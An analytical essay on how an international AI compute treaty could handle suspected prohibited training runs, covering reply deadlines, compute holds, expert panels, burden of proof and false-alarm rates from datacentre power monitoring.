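If the experts take five days and the Council another two, the decision comes on day 7. Suppose a run has been going for 36 hours on 1,000 H100-equivalents at 40% utilization when the question arrives. By day 7 it would reach 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP, well below the draft treaties' limit of 10²⁴, so the chips could keep working. A hold on that cluster would be necessary only if the run were already about 22 days old when the question arrived. The same 36-hour-old run on 10,000 chips would reach 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP by day 7, so the secretariat would have to impose a hold.

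No single official should have this power. Baker and colleagues warn about verification tools that double as enforcement tools, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. The Director-General and an expert on duty could approve a hold together within an hour. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* lets its Director-General change the training limits immediately if inaction poses a security risk, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it. That rule covers limits for everyone, not orders to one site, but a hold could work the same way.

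The experts' finding could determine what happens to a hold if the Council does not vote. If they found the explanation adequate, the hold would end at once unless a majority of the Council voted to keep it. If they found it inadequate, the hold would continue until a majority voted to lift it. A hold that always lapsed without a vote would reward the suspected state's friends for staying away, and one that always continued would reward the requesting state's friends for doing so. Neither the requesting nor the requested state would vote, as when the Chemical Weapons Convention's Council decides whether to stop a challenge inspection.

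Chips are physically easy to stop if they are all in one building. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that an operator can cut the power to a whole facility from a single point, and inspectors or meters can confirm that the chips have stopped. Al Ramiah and colleagues describe hardware that would shut down a cluster by remote command or automatically above a threshold. They acknowledge that this hardware is not ready, so for now a hold would depend on the operator obeying and the secretariat being able to see whether it did.

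The procedure keeps the Convention's ten-day deadline for anomalies that can't get worse while officials exchange letters. For example, if inspectors count the right number of chips but a clerk has entered some serial numbers wrongly, no training run advances in the meantime. Missing chips don't qualify, since someone may be using them elsewhere. A shortfall in last month's chip-hours qualifies only if the current readings match the declaration. The duty to preserve records applies whether or not an anomaly qualifies, and the secretariat can switch to the faster deadlines if new data suggest that a training run is under way.

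### One anomaly, hour by hour

Suppose a state has declared that a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents, drawing roughly 10 megawatts, is used for inference. Readings show the site's power draw rising and falling regularly, about once per second. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, explain that this looks like training because the chips compute together at high power, then exchange results at lower power, and repeat. The secretariat collects a day of readings before it trusts the alarm, and its staff spend another 12 hours ruling out a faulty meter. They send the question 36 hours after the run began.

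At 40% utilization, the chips have done 5.1 × 10²³ FLOP by then and need another 34 hours to reach 10²⁴. The table shows the total at each deadline if they keep running.

| Event | Hours after the question | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Secretariat sends the question | 0 | 5.1 × 10²³ |
| Hold under the illustrative procedure | 24 | 8.6 × 10²³ |
| Run reaches the limit | 34 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ |
| Acknowledgement due under the draft AI treaties | 36 | 1.03 × 10²⁴ |
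| Reply due under the test ban | 48 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ |
| Explanation due under the illustrative procedure | 72 | 1.5 × 10²⁴ |
| Reply due under the draft AI treaties | 120 | 2.2 × 10²⁴ |
| Council decision under the illustrative procedure | 168 | 2.9 × 10²⁴ |
| Reply due under the Chemical Weapons Convention | 240 | 3.9 × 10²⁴ |

Every reply deadline in the table falls after the breach. The run reaches almost four times the limit by the end of the Convention's ten days, and more than twice the limit by the end of the drafts' five days. The illustrative procedure would also fail without its hold, because the total would reach 2.9 × 10²⁴ by the time the Council decided. A faster reply alone would not help, since a state could answer within an hour, deny everything and go on training. With the hold, the total stays at 8.6 × 10²³, and the run stops ten hours before it would reach the limit.

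After the chips stop, the remaining deadlines mainly protect the operator, who wants a quick decision so that work at the site can resume. The secretariat could therefore give a requested state more time to explain without any risk that the run will advance.

The operator may well have an innocent explanation. Companies often evaluate models in bulk overnight, or set aside a group of servers to read users' prompts before other servers write the answers. Kimpson and colleagues list both among the honest workloads that can produce a cycle like training's. In separate work on a single chip, Kimpson tested a published classifier built to recognise disguised training, and it flagged every honest prompt-reading period as training. This result shows how easily an honest site could end up in this procedure, though it does not show that the method is generally poor, because his recordings differed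 from the ones its developers had used.

Experts could check such an explanation fairly quickly, because inference leaves a model's weights unchanged. If the hashes of the weights in the chips' memory were the same on both days, and the network records showed prompts coming in and answers going out, the experts could recommend lifting the hold on day 3. If the weights had changed between the two snapshots and the job logs listed no training, the explanation would fail.

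In that case the hold would also have limited the state's offence. The drafts require states to report runs above 10²² FLOP in advance, so the state would have breached its duty to report but not crossed the main limit. A government can more easily admit the smaller breach, blame a company and hand over the checkpoints.

The example is favourable in some respects. With 8-bit arithmetic, the same chips would have passed the limit after 35 hours, an hour before the question. If the operator were further training an existing model, the drafts' lower limit of 10²³ would apply, and the run would have passed it after seven hours. In either case, a hold could only keep the violation from growing.

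Larger clusters also need a faster hold. If detection takes 36 hours and the hold another 24, the procedure can protect the 10²⁴ limit only for clusters of up to about 11,700 chips. Detection within an hour would raise that maximum to about 28,000. A cluster of 100,000 chips would reach the limit in only seven hours, so the secretariat would have to order the hold almost immediately. The agreement could instead restrict such clusters in advance. Baker and colleagues mention a proposal to lock chips into small fixed groups that are impractical for training, which would suit a site declared as inference-only.

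### Who should judge the explanation

| Judge | Speed | Expertise | Bias | Access to secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requesting state | Hours | High in a few countries, low in most | Strong, if it competes with the requested state | Very limited |
| Secretariat | Hours to days | High | May defend its own instruments | Good, but members may suspect spies on the staff |
| Independent panel | Days if it already exists | High if it includes engineers | Low if both states have accepted its members | Good, through sealed tests |
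| Council | Days to months | Low | Follows alliances and trade | Poor, because many governments would see the data |

The Chemical Weapons Convention lets the requesting state judge the explanation, which is quick. This would work poorly for AI compute, because a state could keep its closest competitor's chips idle by rejecting a sound explanation. Most members would also lack the engineers to tell bulk evaluation from training.

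The secretariat has the engineers and already knows the site. But the anomaly may come from its own monitor, which Scher and Thiergart expect to happen sometimes. In those cases the secretariat would be ruling on its own work. It can still establish that a mismatch exists, as the IAEA's staff did in 1992.

That leaves the explanation to an independent panel. Baker and colleagues quote a 1985 arms-control study by Krass that recommended a permanent commission of highly qualified experts to deal "promptly and objectively" with ambiguities. The panel has to be permanent to meet a five-day deadline, because just appointing three arbitrators could have taken 60 days under North Korea's safeguards agreement. States could approve a list of experts when they join, much as both sides approve inspectors under the draft treaties, and a lottery could pick three of them for each case. The panel must also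 be able to decide what it examines. METR's researchers had to return to OpenAI twice because the data they first received were too limited.

The panel would see very little of a company's property if the parties built the kind of data centre that Harack and colleagues propose, which rival states have verified together and which can run checks without exposing the data. The operator would send in encrypted checkpoints, and the panel would learn only whether a rerun matched. Baker and colleagues note that a compliance test can be limited to a yes or no, and that even a few kilobytes of output might leak an algorithm. If that answer didn't resolve the question, they would widen access gradually, beginning with the operator's own employees.

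The Council is poorly qualified to assess server logs, but only governments can decide whether to impose sanctions or risk a confrontation. The panel of three engineers should therefore give the Council a finding on the explanation, and the Council should decide how to respond. Powerful states would probably refuse to be bound by the panel, but the voting rule above lets a majority of the Council overrule it, provided they do so openly.

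### Silence and lost records

The state in the example might send nothing within 72 hours, or reply that the logs no longer exist. If the secretariat had to prove that a prohibited run took place, a guilty operator could avoid a finding of violation by deleting the files. Requiring the state to prove that no such run took place could instead lead to a finding against an honest operator whose disk failed. Harack and colleagues list this "asymmetric burden of proof for verifying negative claims" among the challenges of verifying AI agreements.

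Under a fairer rule, the secretariat first has to show that readings from its own instruments differ from the declaration by more than an agreed margin of error. The requested state then has to account for the work its chips did. If it can't, the panel may presume only that the unexplained compute went into training. In the example, this would be 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP, enough to breach the duty to report but not the limit. Without a hold, the same silence on day 7 would let the panel presume 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would support a much more serious charge.

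MIRI's draft already contains a different kind of presumption, that unauthorised development above the limits aims at superintelligence. This settles the purpose of a run but not whether the run took place, which is the point in doubt when a power reading is unexplained.

The reason the evidence is missing should also count. A refusal to answer would be a procedural violation, and the hold would continue. If software deleted the logs on a schedule the agreement allows, before the question was asked, the state would have done nothing wrong, but it would still need other evidence, such as a rerun of its declared work. Evidence lost after the preservation order would be more suspicious, and the panel could treat the loss as a procedural violation even if nobody proves intent.

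Repeated losses of records are much stronger evidence of dishonesty than a single lost file. An honest operator that loses the relevant records in 1% of cases has about a 0.01% chance of losing them in at least three out of ten independent cases. Baker and colleagues suggest partial penalties against a state that tries to combine several ambiguous violations into a large one. The agreement could also require an expensive check instead of a penalty. Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA commonly responds to some ambiguous findings by re-establishing a nuclear facility's whole inventory, which is slow and expensive. A full chip count and an extensive rerun at the state's own cost would give operators a similar reason to keep good records.

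### How many alarms would be false

Critics of fast procedures can fairly object that most alarms will be false. The expected number is simple to calculate:

False alarms = number of sites × checks per site × false-alarm rate

Kimpson and colleagues set their detector to raise a false alarm in 1% of five-minute readings. At 288 readings a day, 500 honest sites would produce 1,440 false alarms daily. When the researchers combined the readings over a whole day, they got three false alarms in 2,000 simulated honest days, or 0.15%. At that rate, 500 sites would produce about 274 false alarms a year, though with so few events the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 90 to 800. All these data come from a computer model of a data centre, and the part that simulates inference has not been checked against real measurements.

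If two of the 500 sites started a prohibited run each year and the monitor caught both, fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be genuine. An alarm alone therefore can't justify a hold, let alone a presumption of guilt. If the secretariat compared each alarm with data from its network taps, and this cleared 19 out of 20 false ones, it would send questions to about 16 sites a year, two of which would have committed real violations.

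This only works if the second instrument makes different mistakes from the first. Another power meter would misread bulk evaluation in the same way, whereas a network tap might show the finished answers leaving the building. False alarms would also not be spread randomly across honest sites, since a site with an unusual workload might set off the alarm every day. To handle this, Kimpson and colleagues suggest keeping a list of known innocent signals at each facility, an idea they borrow from gravitational-wave astronomy.

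### Objections to short deadlines and holds

Operators would object to the cost of halting lawful work. At $2 per H100-hour, a rental price that Baker and colleagues use in one of their estimates, 10,000 idle chips cost $480,000 a day. A hold that ends with a good explanation after 72 hours has lasted two days and cost about $1 million, and one that lasts until the Council decides costs almost $3 million. Fourteen wrongful two-day holds a year would cost about $13 million. If all 500 sites had 10,000 chips, that would be less than 0.02% of what the chips would rent for in a year. The members could compensate operators from a common fund at that price, but the fund could not easily make up for customers who left, or for a hospital that lost a service it relied on.

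The hold can be gentler when the declared work is inference. If slower connections between the chips cut the hidden run's utilization from 40% to 4%, as in the earlier example, the total would rise from 8.6 × 10²³ to 9.9 × 10²³ FLOP by day 5. The run would then be just under the limit, but would cross it before the Council's decision on day 7. The secretariat could therefore start by slowing the connections and cut the power only if the explanation was inadequate.

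A hostile government could use the procedure to harass a competitor. The draft treaties allow 20 challenge inspections a year in one country. If each came with a six-day hold on the same site, its chips could stand idle for 120 days a year. So a state's request should trigger a hold only if the secretariat's own instruments show an anomaly. States could still send groundless questions, which would take up the other side's staff time. The test ban's penalties for frivolous requests seem a reasonable answer.

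The fear of spying is harder to dispel. Harack and colleagues call the tension between transparency and security the central political challenge for some of these agreements. Preservation helps because the files stay where they are, and MIRI's draft forbids inspectors to take data or storage devices out of a training facility. The monitoring data may also reveal little, since Scher and Thiergart think that chip activity would look very similar whether a model was answering questions about sports or cybersecurity. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier could pick hashes of users' prompts at random, without seeing the prompts themselves, and the operator would keep only the prompts that match.

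These measures would probably satisfy many commercial operators. States would find them harder to accept at military sites, because even a power reading can show when an intelligence service is unusually busy. A state might prefer to keep military and intelligence work on separate clusters too small to reach the limit before a ruling.

Small states might struggle to answer in a day, given that dozens of OPCW members had still not named an airport for inspectors after 28 years. But the first day requires only an acknowledgement and a transfer of data, and meters and software could send most of the data automatically. A small country that hosts a foreign company's data centre could authorise the company's engineers to reply directly, while remaining responsible for the answer. Paul Triolo, speaking to VOA about the planned US–China incident channel, suggested that dedicated technical staff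 could work within existing AI safety institutions. Small states could share such staff. If they still needed more than 72 hours for the explanation, the secretariat could extend that deadline once a hold was in place.

Haste could also turn an error into a crisis. American analysts first took the 1997 tremor for a nuclear test, and a government that had to act within a day might have acted on that mistake. The procedure reduces this risk by keeping the first five days technical and confidential. The question would describe a reading without alleging a violation, and the hold would follow from a published formula. A state that felt cornered might still threaten to withdraw, as North Korea did, so the hold would have to bind it during the withdrawal notice period, which lasts 12 months in MIRI's draft.

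The United States and China, the two governments that matter most, are a long way from accepting any of this. When they agreed in September to set up their incident channel, President Trump said he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). VOA reports that Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the summit's limited results may be close to the most that the relationship can bear. Technical readiness is also uncertain, since even after five years of serious effort, states could only "maybe" verify an agreement on detecting and responding to computational emergencies, according to Harack and colleagues.

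If the two governments signed an agreement like MIRI's, which permits sabotage and military strikes against prohibited development, a hold would make a rash decision less likely. A government that believes its rival is about to finish a dangerous model has to decide immediately whether to attack. If meters it trusts show that the chips have stopped, it can wait a week for the experts and the Council.
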